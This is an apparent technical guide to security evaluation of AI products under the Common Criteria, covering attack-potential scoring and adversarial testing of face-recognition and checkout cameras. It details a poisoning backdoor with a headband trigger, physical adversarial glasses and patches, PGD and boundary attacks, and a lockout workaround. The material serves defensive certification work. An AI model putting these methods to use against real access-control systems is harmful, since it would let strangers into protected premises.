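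This claim also allows unlimited images, which matters because a lockout slows an attacker only if he cannot get round it. If a successful match resets the failure counter, an attacker who owns the device can enrol his own face, show it after every fourth failure and keep trying indefinitely.

For poisoning, the weak wording is often about reputation, such as "the training images come from a trusted supplier". A laboratory can check the contract, but this shows nothing about the network. Suppose someone at the supplier takes pictures of many different people, adds the same checked headband to each and labels them all as one person. The network learns to treat the headband as a face. An accomplice who works in the building enrols while wearing it, and afterwards anyone in such a headband can get in. A testable claim against this is:

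> An employee of the image supplier who can add, alter or relabel up to 1% of the purchased images cannot create a backdoor that opens the door. The laboratory alters that share of a copy of the images without telling the manufacturer which ones, and the manufacturer checks the data and trains a network as usual. Strangers wearing the laboratory's trigger then open the door in at most 3 of 300 attempts, even if an accomplice wore the trigger when enrolling. The laboratory also searches the network that ships, using the methods listed in the test plan, and finds no trigger that opens the door more often than this.

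The trial with altered images tests the manufacturer's data checks and training, while the search tests the network that customers receive. A search can miss a trigger, so the claim is easier to refute than to confirm, and a buyer should read the list of methods. This is also the most expensive of the three claims to test because it requires retraining, which the laboratory cannot do without the manufacturer's help.

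### What ISO/IEC 26160 would add

Two manufacturers could write these claims so differently that buyers would struggle to compare their products. The planned standard ISO/IEC 26160 could reduce that problem. According to ISO, it will provide application notes, which explain how to apply existing rules to AI, for the assurance requirements and work units in the Common Criteria framework. Assurance requirements, such as AVA_VAN, set out what the developer must supply and what the laboratory must examine. Work units are the individual steps that an evaluator carries out. For example, a note could specify whether a network's parameters count as part of the implementation.

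ISO says the document also "considers" a class of AI-specific functional requirements, which would describe what the product itself must do. The existing catalogue, in ISO/IEC's 2026 edition of Part 2, covers security functions common to many IT products. Manufacturers can already define their own additional requirements, and ISO/IEC's 2025 final draft of Part 1 has a section on these "extended components". A shared class would give manufacturers the same wording to start from. But "considers" is a weaker commitment than "provides", which ISO uses for the application notes, so manufacturers should not count on getting the class.

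The standard is at an early stage. The vote on the new project closed on 16 November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and the project began on 3 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). By June 2026 a working group had prepared a draft, but the project was still at stage 20.00 (registered in the committee's work programme), which comes before the formal rounds of comment.

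### Attacking the model or the assets around it

Evaluators also disagree about where a laboratory should direct its attacks. The programme for 1 October 2026 at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome included two opposing views.

The first came from Ilyes Azouani, who directs AI testing at the French laboratory CLR Labs, according to ICCC's 2026 agenda. His talk, *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), presents a modular protection profile for any kind of machine-learning system. He observes that current evaluations concentrate on exploiting the model itself, and instead proposes conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing of the AI-specific assets that prEN 18282 defines. Laboratories already have the skills for this, and the results are usually clear, since a tester has either read the parameters or failed to.

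On the door terminal, this approach would find an update that anyone can forge, a memory chip that anyone can read or a maintenance port that lets an intruder change the threshold. It could easily miss the printed glasses, because their wearer neither reads nor alters any of the assets. It could also miss the headband, because a properly signed update would deliver the backdoored network intact. The profile might avoid these gaps if its vulnerability analysis treats the camera's input as a way to attack, but this is unclear from the abstract. The profile takes its assets from CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282, which has the opposite focus. The draft excludes conventional security requirements for the supporting infrastructure from its scope and has a separate clause on adversarial testing.

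Seira Hidano of KDDI Research, a project editor of the draft standard ISO/IEC 25959, took the opposite view in *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026). His abstract calls traditional cybersecurity measures "often insufficient" against adversarial examples, data poisoning and model inversion, and his team is developing realistic attack scenarios against deep-learning models. The BSI also concludes that IT security methods alone cannot fully protect against such attacks, although it assumes that those methods are in place. Hidano does not propose dropping conventional tests. But a laboratory that attacked only the terminal's neural network would find the glasses, might find the headband and would miss the maintenance port. It might also fail the terminal because of a pixel pattern that no camera could reproduce.

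Allahbakhsh and colleagues offer a way to combine the two. They consider a system penetrated if an attacker can feasibly make its AI-governed behaviour violate an operational objective under a stated threat model. If the objective is to admit only authorised people, a stranger who gets in has penetrated the system, whether by wearing glasses or by using the port to alter the threshold. The paper is a conceptual proposal, illustrated with an AI assistant for security analysts, so it does not show how well the method works on a device.

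This approach would miss model theft, because a terminal still admits only the right people after someone has copied its network. The manufacturer would have to add an objective that the network stays secret. The approach could also understate a near miss. If the glasses raise a stranger's similarity score from 0.2 to 0.58, the door stays shut, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues would report "behavioral susceptibility" instead of penetration. An update that lowered the threshold to 0.55 would then let the stranger in, so the laboratory should record the score as well as the outcome.

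Another category, conditional penetration, covers attacks that work only in certain circumstances. If adversarial glasses fool the device only in dim light, the Common Criteria verdict depends on the conditions stated in the claim. If the claim covers only light levels of 200 lux or more, an attack that works only below 200 lux does not refute it, though a buyer with a dark entrance would want to know about the attack.

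The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is working on a broader method. According to *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026), ANSSI has run a working group with French laboratories since 2025, and the group has produced approaches based on the Common Criteria "with some extensions". These approaches are not tied to a particular use or evaluation level, and the group wants international approval for them. None of the three conference abstracts reports testing the competing approaches on the same device. Hidano's abstract mentions possible follow-up projects to test the ISO/IEC 25959 metrics on a model target of evaluation.

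## How attack potential is scored, and how the scale is being adapted to machine learning

The claims for the door terminal specify an attacker with enhanced-basic attack potential. If the laboratory finds a way to open the door, it must still decide whether an attacker of that strength could do the same, so it scores the effort the attack needs. The existing scale was developed for conventional software and hardware, and standards writers have begun to adapt it to deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks.

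### The points table

The Common Criteria methodology scores an attack on five factors. Elapsed time is the total time an attacker spends finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise is general skill. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks.

Knowledge of the product is rated by how closely the developer guards the information. Outsiders get restricted information only under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive information stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals know critical information. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and to how many units. Access is easy if the attack takes less than a day and fewer than ten units, moderate if it takes less than a month and fewer than 100 units, and difficult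 beyond that. Equipment is standard if anyone can obtain it, specialised if an attacker can acquire it without undue effort, and bespoke if it is custom-made, tightly controlled or very expensive.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a fortnight 2; up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
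| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none means the attack is not exploitable |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

The laboratory adds up the five values, and the total determines which AVA_VAN levels the product can still pass. The last column of the table below applies the EU scheme's split between Substantial and High.

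| Total points | Attack potential needed | AVA_VAN levels the product can still pass | EU assurance level still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | 1 and 2 | Substantial |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 | High, at AVA_VAN 3 only |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 | High, up to AVA_VAN 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | 1 to 5 | High, up to AVA_VAN 5 |

A product fails if even one successful attack scores too low. The door terminal claims AVA_VAN level 3, so it fails if any working attack scores 13 or less. If a working attack scores 14 or more, the terminal does not fail because of it, and the laboratory records the weakness as a residual vulnerability, which only an attacker stronger than the one named in the claim could exploit.

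The attack-potential scale and the EU Cybersecurity Act's assurance levels both use the words "basic" and "high", but with different meanings. No AVA_VAN level corresponds to Basic, the Act's lowest assurance level. At the Act's High level, the weakest attack allowed to succeed may score 14, 20 or 25 points, depending on the AVA_VAN level. Buyers therefore need to see both the AVA_VAN level and the EU level on the label.

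These totals are approximate. The Common Criteria methodology describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for the type of technology. An evaluator may pick a value between two entries, for example when a design is mostly public but the developer has altered it. The total also doesn't account for luck, but an evaluator can justify a different rating if the attack relies on unlikely events. Several weaknesses that are each rated hard to exploit may also allow an easier attack when combined.

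ISO/IEC published a new edition of the methodology, ISO/IEC 18045:2026, in May 2026. Its list of main changes includes revised terminology and work units but no new point values, so the table above, from the 2022 edition, probably still holds. A laboratory should check the annex on vulnerability assessment before citing scores under the new edition, because the annex is binding and the short list might omit a change to it.

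### Scoring an ordinary software attack

In an invented example, an attacker buys a network camera whose maintenance page does not check the length of an input. He needs nine days to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it (2 points). He is proficient (3), uses only public information (0), needs a few minutes' access to the victim's camera (1) and works with free tools (0). The total is 6, so the camera fails at every AVA_VAN level.

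Suppose that instead of repairing the flaw, the manufacturer encrypts the camera's software and keeps the key in a protected chip. Finding the flaw now takes an expert (6) a month (4) with specialised equipment for reading the chip (4), plus the same brief access (1). The total rises to 15, and the camera can pass at level 3 with the flaw still in place. The score measures the effort needed to reach a weakness, so secrecy alone can raise it. This matters for trained models because their weaknesses are hard to repair, but a manufacturer can hide their parameters.

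The score is based on the time an attacker would need. Once a laboratory has shown that the full attack is realistic, it may stop and estimate the rest, provided it documents its reasoning. This allows a laboratory with a budget of a few weeks to assess an attack that takes six months.

The methodology's own worked example concerns guessing a PIN, and it comes closer to machine learning because a single guess succeeds only by chance. Users choose PINs of four to six different digits, without simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possibilities if a user picks the shortest length. An attacker can enter 60 guesses an hour without triggering the lock, so he needs 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours, on average. A layman with standard equipment can manage that within days, and the methodology gives the attack a total of 1 point. (The text describes access as "easy", which would add a second point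 under the table. The total of 1 is right only if access is unlimited.)

The PIN example converts a probability into a time. A laboratory could do the same for a sticker that fools a camera in one attempt out of 50, but 50 attempts with the same sticker may all fail for the same reason, whereas a search through every PIN must eventually succeed.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The generic table scores an attack once, from discovery to success, so the score is a poor measure of how hard the attack is for the next person, who may only have to download a tool. For smart cards, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) gives one set of points for identification (developing and demonstrating the attack) and another for exploitation (repeating it on another card). Evaluators score exploitation on the assumption that a different attacker repeats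 the attack by following a script written by the first.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: under an hour / a day / a week / a month / longer | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
| Expertise: layman / proficient / expert / several fields | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Knowledge: public / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 |
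| Cards needed: under 10 / under 30 / under 100 / more | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Equipment: none / standard / specialised / bespoke / several bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |

The laboratory adds both columns together. A total of 15 or less earns no rating. A card resists basic attackers if the easiest attack scores 16 to 20, enhanced-basic attackers at 21 to 24, moderate ones at 25 to 30 and high ones from 31. (The table leaves out some special cases, including a few extra points for attacks that demonstrably take more than four months.)

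These values apply only to smart cards and similar devices, but they illustrate how the split would affect the score of an attack on a trained model. For example, a sticker could make the camera of an automated supermarket checkout recognise an expensive bottle as a cheap one. An expert (5) with an ordinary computer (1) designs the sticker in three weeks (3), which gives 9 points for identification. Once the expert puts the image file online, anyone with a printer (2) can use it within minutes, so exploitation adds only 2 points and the total of 11 earns no rating.

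If the checkouts instead differ so much that every thief must repeat the expert's work, exploitation scores 6 for time, 4 for expertise and 2 for equipment. The total rises to 21, enough to resist an enhanced-basic attacker. The generic table gives 11 points in both cases (4 for time, 6 for expertise and 1 for access) because it covers only the first successful attack.

ENISA's rule on shared secrets also carries over to model extraction. If an attacker recovers a master key that every card contains, exploitation generally earns no points, because the script can include the key. A manufacturer usually installs the same model parameters on every unit of a product, so an attacker who reads them from one unit has them for all. By the same reasoning, stealing the model would earn points only for identification.

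The assumption that attackers share everything is a worst case, as ENISA acknowledges. Rival criminals may keep a profitable attack to themselves. The assumption seems more realistic for machine learning, since researchers often publish their attack code.

ENISA issued this version of the smart-card rules as a draft awaiting adoption by the European Commission. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), which covers products in tamper-resistant housings, makes the same split with different values. An AI-specific table would therefore follow established practice.

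### Biometric spoofing as a precedent

Evaluators have already had to test biometric systems, whose recognition sometimes fails. The ISO/IEC 19989 series, published in 2020, extends the Common Criteria requirements and evaluation method to these systems. It covers ordinary recognition errors and presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake such as a printed photograph, a mask or an artificial fingerprint.

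A tester of such a system presents a mask many times and reports how often the system accepts it. The related testing standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, calls for separate error rates for different kinds of fake, because an average could hide one kind that nearly always succeeds. A laboratory testing printed glasses, patches and masks on the door terminal could report its results the same way.

As a precedent, biometric testing offers a way to measure an attack's success but not a way to score the attacker's knowledge of a neural network. An attacker who makes a spoof copies an enrolled person, so they need a photograph or fingerprint of the victim but hardly need to know how the recognition software works. An adversarial pattern need not resemble anyone, but its designer may need the model's parameters or a substitute for them.

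### The proposal for ISO/IEC 25959

ISO/IEC 25959 would supply the missing attack-potential table. The original proposal, which the British Standards Institution published for comment as *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, describes the table as being for image recognition based on deep learning and gives face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance as examples. Other fields can also use the table.

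DIN dates the project from 18 September 2025 and lists it as a working draft, an early stage at which experts are still writing the text. According to the ICCC abstract for an October 2026 talk by one of the project's editors, eight national bodies supported the project, and its eight editors come from China, Japan, Korea and the United States. The abstract also mentions large language models and AI agents, well beyond image recognition. A table that covers both door cameras and chatbots could end up nearly as generic as the one it is meant to improve.

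The proposal criticizes the existing table on two grounds. The first is that it contains nothing specific to deep learning, so a laboratory cannot apply it to a deep-learning product without changes or extra guidance. This criticism is fair, because two laboratories could score the same attack differently. If the architecture of the checkout's network is public but its parameters are secret, one laboratory might score the attacker's knowledge as public and another as critical, a difference of 11 points, which is enough to move an attack across two bands.

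The second complaint is that the table has four levels of attacker, while laws such as the EU Cybersecurity Act have three levels of assurance. This is less serious, because the EU scheme already assigns each AVA_VAN level to Substantial or High. The gap is at the EU's Basic level, for which the scheme has no AVA_VAN level. The proposal promises guidance on matching the two scales but does not yet give any.

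### Using the score to choose which attacks to test

The proposal's main practical argument is about the volume of research. By its count, about 2,750 publications from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. Another 613 have "poisoning attacks" and 568 have "deep learning privacy". At half an hour each, the 2,750 papers alone would occupy one evaluator for about 34 weeks.

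The comparison with buffer overflows is somewhat unfair, because laboratories find most conventional flaws in vulnerability databases, so few of these flaws need a paper, and because many papers on adversarial attacks propose defences or repeat known methods. Still, no laboratory could examine all the papers on adversarial attacks for one product, so laboratories need a defensible way to choose which ones to examine.

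The proposal would use attack potential to filter published attacks. Suppose a product claims AVA_VAN level 2, which means it must resist attacks scoring 9 or less. A paper describes an attack that needs an expert (6) and sensitive design information (7). These two factors already add up to 13, so the laboratory can set the paper aside without reproducing the attack. The proposal also suggests that researchers state each factor's value in their papers, which would speed up the filtering.

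It argues that the burden is heaviest in low-assurance evaluations, which should take only a few months. But the Common Criteria methodology expects evaluators at AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2 to know only what appears in security bulletins and mailing lists, not specific conference papers or university theses. They may have to search public sources to keep that knowledge current, but research papers become part of the expected search only from level 3. This limit is sensible for ordinary software, but an evaluator who applied it literally to a trained model could skip most of what is known about attacking it. At the lower levels, a filtered list of attacks would therefore help more by adding attacks that evaluators might otherwise miss than by reducing their work.

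The proposal sketches three cases, according to the risk to users:

- When the risk is low, as in image recognition for personal use that is not critical to security, the laboratory concentrates on black-box attacks by someone who knows little about deep learning. It leaves out attacks that require the attacker to train a model.
- When the risk is significant, as with the automated checkout, it concentrates on physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated in the real world. It spends little time on subtle changes to a digital image.
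- When the risk is high, as in autonomous driving, it assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the architecture, the training settings and the defence. It looks for attacks that have broken the same or a similar defence. It also takes promising digital attacks and makes them robust to changes in camera view, position and lighting.

These cases probably correspond to the EU assurance levels Basic, Substantial and High. If so, the first case lies outside the EU's Common Criteria scheme, the checkout falls under AVA_VAN 1 or 2, and white-box testing begins at AVA_VAN 3.

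The sequence mixes the question of whether an attack is relevant to a device with the question of how many points it scores. At every level of risk, an attack is relevant only if it still works after being printed and seen through a camera. The attacker's knowledge determines the score. If someone has put a sticker's design online, an attacker can print it and fool a personal gadget as easily as a checkout. The rule for the low-risk case would also be wrong where one person trains a model and everyone else downloads the result. ENISA scores exploitation separately, which would account for this, and the new table will need something similar.

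### White-box tests and attackers who build a substitute

The third case also raises a scoring problem. If a product claims AVA_VAN level 3, only attacks scoring 13 or less matter. A white-box attack that really required critical information (11 points) and an expert (6 points) would score 17, so it could not cause the product to fail, and testing it would seem pointless.

It is worth testing because an attacker may not need the secret information, if an attack designed on a substitute, or surrogate, model also works on the product. For the checkout, the two routes might score as follows under the generic table:

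| Factor | Obtains the checkout's parameters | Trains a surrogate on photographs of the goods |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One week: 1 | One month: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Critical: 11 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 19, moderate | 11, enhanced-basic |

The checkout passes level 3 if the laboratory scores only the first route, but fails if the second route works. The laboratory therefore has to test whether a sticker designed on a surrogate fools the real checkout often enough to break the claim. If it does not, only the first route's score of 19 counts.

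ENISA already has a comparable rule for smart cards. Laboratories sometimes receive "open samples", cards that let them run test software or bypass some of the protections. The laboratory must then score the attack twice, once as it was carried out, with added points for how hard the open sample is to obtain, and once as an outsider would have to do it on a normal card. The final score is normally the lower of the two. A laboratory that receives a network's parameters is in much the same position. The score should not fall because the manufacturer shared the parameters with the laboratory, or rise because the laboratory used them when a lower-scoring route exists.

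ENISA also considers "sibling products", which are already on sale and resemble the card but have fewer protections. An attacker can practise on these, for example by training a neural network on a sibling's power consumption and then using it against the card. A surrogate model serves a similar purpose but is easier to obtain, because it need not come from the same manufacturer and may be a public network trained by people who have never seen the product.

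### Rewording the other factors

The proposal is to replace or refine the table's general terms with ones that deep-learning papers use, such as black-box and white-box access, time on graphics processors (GPUs), the minimum number of queries, and imperceptibility (how hard a change is for people to notice). It does not assign each term to a factor. Most terms clearly fit one, but each raises a problem.

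GPU time would belong under elapsed time. GPUs run unattended, and under ENISA's document on tamper-resistant housings, laboratories divide unattended time by three, so 24 hours of computation would count as one eight-hour working day. Scoring is harder when an attacker can use more equipment to save time. A month on one GPU scores 4 points for time. If 30 rented GPUs do the same work in a day, time scores 0, and the total depends on whether 30 GPUs count as specialised equipment (4 points) or standard equipment (0).

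The smart-card rules rate a single high-end GPU card as standard equipment and use a purchase price of €10,000 as a guide to where specialised equipment begins. Thirty high-end cards would exceed that price, but renting them for a day could cost far less. A table for deep learning should probably set its limits by the cost of the computation, because under limits based on hardware prices, a product would get credit for resisting attackers who cannot rent.

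The number of queries an attack needs greatly affects the attacker's opportunity when he must use someone else's device, because each query risks discovery. If he can buy his own, the number mostly affects how long the attack takes. At one image per second, 1,000 queries take about 17 minutes and 100,000 take about 28 hours, a difference that adds a single point to the score. A table that gave many points for high query counts would suit models on remote servers but overrate the security of a device on open sale.

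Imperceptibility could also be scored under opportunity, since a conspicuous attack is easier to stop. Much of the research requires changes too small for people to see. But an attacker at an unattended door at night has no one to hide from, and a busy cashier may not be surprised by an odd sticker on a bottle. The laboratory should require a subtle attack only where someone nearby would notice an obvious one. Otherwise it would overstate the effort the attacker needs.

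Expertise is the factor changing fastest. ENISA's smart-card rules define an expert partly as someone who can implement a newly published attack from a paper, while a proficient attacker follows an existing procedure. An AI tool that turned the paper into working code would remove much of that difference. In the generic table, replacing an expert with a proficient person lowers the score by 3 points. An attack that scored 15 would then score 12, and a product that had passed at AVA_VAN 3 would fail. The methodology already allows for freely available tools that need little skill, so it can include AI tools without a new principle, but laboratories have no agreed view of how much help to assume. The organisers of the 2026 ICCC panel *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation* list the calculation of attack potential among the things AI is changing, but give no figures.

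### Work done before the product exists, and attacks that work sometimes

Some of the effort behind an attack on a model comes before the product is on sale, as researchers may have spent years developing the method and released the code. Under the smart-card rules, the first evaluations count the time spent developing a new type of attack. The certification body can set a date after which that time no longer adds points, and every laboratory then treats the method as known. The same rule would work for published adversarial attacks, and it is one reason scores fall over time.

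Poisoning fits the table worse, because the table measures access to the finished product, while a saboteur at an image supplier needs access to data before any product exists. If the laboratory scored only the later part of the attack, in which an accomplice wears a headband at the door, a backdoor would seem to require almost no effort. A better approach would score access to the training data as its own window of opportunity, taking account of how many images the saboteur must alter and how likely the manufacturer is to notice. The score would also depend on the attacker, since a supplier's employee already has this access and a stranger must first break in or get hired. The security target must therefore specify which attacker the claim covers.

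The existing method is hardest to apply to attacks that succeed only some of the time, as attacks on models often do. A laboratory sorts attack scenarios into those that worked and those that did not, and scores only those that worked. A sticker that fools the checkout in 2% of attempts does not clearly belong in either group.

One solution is to convert the rate into effort, as the PIN example does. At 2%, a thief needs 50 attempts on average, and he can make them only if the staff do not notice him. The smart-card rules similarly add points for the number of cards the attacker must try when an attack works on only some cards. Both conversions assume that the attacker can keep trying and that the attempts are reasonably independent. Another solution is to set a limit in the claim, such as the 3 openings in 300 attempts allowed for the door terminal. The laboratory first checks whether the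 attack exceeds the limit and, if so, scores the effort of preparing it. This is easier to apply consistently, but the limit matters as much as the score, and a manufacturer could choose a generous one.

### Severity scores that include the harm

Researchers have built other scores for attacks on machine learning, mostly to help organisations decide which risks to deal with first. Unlike attack potential, these scores also rate the harm an attack would do. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the manufacturer accounts for that harm beforehand by choosing a higher AVA_VAN level for a product that protects something valuable, and the laboratory then scores only the effort the attack takes.

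In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) asked eight experts to compare attack attributes in pairs, for example whether access to a sensor is harder to obtain than access to similar data. They converted the answers into weights with the analytic hierarchy process, a standard method for group decisions. The weights cover what the attacker needs and the attack's complexity, impact and performance. The experts agreed fairly strongly, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

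The raters gave the most weight to what the attacker needs. They ranked black-box evasion and query-based model extraction as the most severe attacks because these require little from the attacker. Poisoning ranked low despite its impact because the attacker must be able to write to the training data. These results offer a starting point for an AI-specific points table, which has no agreed values yet. But they come from eight people who were considering corporate computer systems. A device maker that buys images from an outside supplier may be easier to poison than they assumed.

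*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) multiplies an attack's feasibility against a particular system by its success rate and the harm it does, then scales the result from 0 to 10. It rates digital and physical versions separately before combining them, which avoids one of the problems in the ISO/IEC 25959 cases. In its collection of published attacks, digital versions succeeded more often than physical ones in every field that had both.

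Including a success rate is a clear advantage over the generic table. However, a language model extracted the rates from published papers on similar systems. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. That is good enough for deciding what to test first, which is also the purpose of the filter in the ISO/IEC 25959 proposal, but certification requires rates measured on the product itself.

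FRAME multiplies its factors, so a single zero reduces the whole risk to zero, however easy everything else is. The Common Criteria table adds points, and only a window of opportunity rated "none" has the same effect. Otherwise, a shortage of one resource adds to the total. Addition suits cases where attackers can exchange money for time or skill, and it also lets very different attacks reach the same total.

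*RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring the security of machine learning in autonomous vehicles, describes the attacker's effort with four values that the user must interpret separately, instead of a single number. A certification scheme needs one rule for passing or failing, so it can't drop the total, but the laboratory can report the five factor values alongside it. These values show how much the score depends on secrecy. A score of 14 could drop sharply after one leak if 11 of the points come from secret parameters, but not if all 14 come from time, skill and equipment.

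## Testing resistance to adversarial examples

A laboratory can score an attack only after finding one that works, so a product's result depends on how hard the laboratory looked. For adversarial examples, it works in this order:

1. It fixes the perturbation set, the alterations the attacker may make.
2. It chooses attacks that fit the attacker named in the claim.
3. It runs them and counts the results.
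4. It checks that the attacks were strong enough for their failure to mean something.
5. It reports the results with the conditions that produced them.

ETSI's technical report TR 104 066, *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), describes 20 attack techniques that a laboratory can choose from. It covers testing the network as a component, but not together with the rest of the product. It therefore helps with the early digital tests of the door terminal, but not with the test at the door.

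### Choosing the permitted alterations

In a digital image, each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. Most research limits how much an attacker may change any of these values. A common limit is 8, written 8/255, and most people would hardly notice a change that small. This measure, the largest change to any single value, is called ℓ∞. Two others are ℓ2, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and ℓ0, the number of values changed.

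The choice matters because a network can resist one kind of change and not another. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, includes attacks under several measures, on the grounds that a single measure can hide the worst failures. ETSI also lists an attack that only rotates and shifts the image, and someone at a door could produce much the same effect by tilting his head.

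Tests need a limit on the size of the change, because a success rate measured without one gives no information about the product. As ETSI points out, the well-known Carlini/Wagner attack has no such limit and so always succeeds.

The claim for the door terminal covers attacks with printed glasses, patches and paper masks. These can change a small part of the image by any amount, so a test that limits the change in each pixel to 8/255 would be the wrong test of the claim. The laboratory may still run that test first, because it can try thousands of digital images overnight and find which faces are easiest to confuse before it prints anything.

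### Attacks with full knowledge of the network

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and alters the image to increase the loss:

> maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over every δ in S

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, f the network, L the loss, δ the alteration and S the perturbation set. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, he minimises L(f(x + δ), t) instead.

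The standard way to solve this is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient shows, for each colour value, whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the loss. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original image, usually with a little random noise added.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the current image.
3. Move every colour value one small step in the direction that increases the loss.
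4. Bring any value that has moved too far back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep an image that the network gets wrong.

Each round computes x′ = clip(x + α · sign(∇L)), where x is now the current image, α is the step size and "clip" is the correction in step 4. Suppose three colour values are 100, 150 and 200, the limit is 8, the step is 2 and there is no random noise. If the loss rises when the first and third values increase and the second decreases, one round gives 102, 148 and 202. If these directions stay the same, the values reach the limit after four rounds, at 108, 142 and 208. *Auto-ART* uses this limit and step size but runs 100 rounds, which lets the attack reverse direction for some values as the others change.

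The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step. It is quick but much weaker than PGD, because the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the loss further away. PGD can fail if the tester chooses a bad step size. The auto-PGD variant avoids this by adjusting the step size during the attack and restarting from the best image so far whenever it reduces the step size.

### Attacks with less knowledge

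If the product reports a score, an attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing inside the network. He raises one colour value slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two scores. A single step that covers all 37,632 values in an image of 112 by 112 pixels would take about 75,000 queries, or 21 hours at one query a second. ZOO, an attack that works this way, saves queries by changing only a few values at a time. Square Attack recolours random squares in the image and keeps the changes that help, without estimating a gradient. ETSI describes Square Attack as highly query-efficient in its text but rates its efficiency as low in its summary table, so a laboratory should measure the number of queries itself.

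A boundary attack can work even though the door terminal shows only a green or red light. The attacker starts with a picture that opens the door, such as an employee's photograph, and blends in a stranger's face in small steps, keeping each change only if the door still opens. The final picture looks much like the stranger but still opens the door. With five attempts before each ten-minute lockout, 1,000 queries would take about 33 hours. On a terminal he owns, the attacker may be able to avoid the lockout by enrolling his own face.

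An attacker can also design images on a surrogate model, without querying the product before the attack. An extracted copy of the product's own network would make an even better surrogate. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, tested face-recognition networks this way. For most of their attacks, they computed the altered images on a public network, ArcFace, then showed them to competitors' networks that the attack software had never queried. Many of the images still fooled those networks.

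For a Common Criteria evaluation, the laboratory should normally run the white-box attack first, since it gives the best chance of finding a weakness. If that attack succeeds, the laboratory tries the surrogate-model attack, which may have a lower attack-potential score.

### Patches that survive a printer and a camera

A pixel pattern computed for one photograph usually stops working when the wearer turns his head. To make a pattern that keeps working, the tester optimises it over many versions of the scene at once. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the altered image as

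> x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where p is the printed pattern and M is a mask that equals 1 where the glasses or patch cover the face and 0 elsewhere. The face outside the pattern stays as it was.

The tester pastes the current pattern onto several photographs of the wearer and applies random changes of angle, size, brightness and blur. The tester then measures the network's performance on each version, averages the results, and adjusts the pattern to shift the average in the attacker's favour. This method, called expectation over transformation, steers the optimisation away from patterns that work only at one exact angle, because they score badly on average. Testers often add penalties for colours that a printer can't reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur.

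How well the pattern works depends on how closely the simulated changes match real conditions. If the tester simulates head turns of up to 10 degrees but people at the door turn by 20, the glasses may fail for a reason that an attacker could easily fix. The laboratory should photograph the printed item through the terminal's own camera, compare the picture with the simulation, and correct the simulation before printing again.

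### Counting the results

Suppose a laboratory tests a network on 1,000 images. The network classifies 950 correctly before the attack and 460 afterwards, so the attack has turned 490 correct answers into wrong ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Correct before the attack ÷ all images | 950/1,000 = 95% |
| Robust accuracy | Correct after the attack ÷ all images | 460/1,000 = 46% |
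| Attack success rate | Correct answers turned wrong ÷ correct before the attack | 490/950 ≈ 52% |

Wang and colleagues instead calculate the success rate by dividing the successes by the number of adversarial examples. This would give 49% if the laboratory attacked all 1,000 images and counted only the 490 new errors. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (discussed below) uses the misclassification rate under attack, which includes the 50 images the network already had wrong and gives 54%. All three figures describe the same test, so a report should give the counts as well as the percentage.

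When a laboratory runs several attacks, it should count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. If one attack fools the network on 300 images and another on 350, with 160 in both groups, the two attacks together fool it on 490 images. Robust accuracy measured with either attack alone would be 60% or more.

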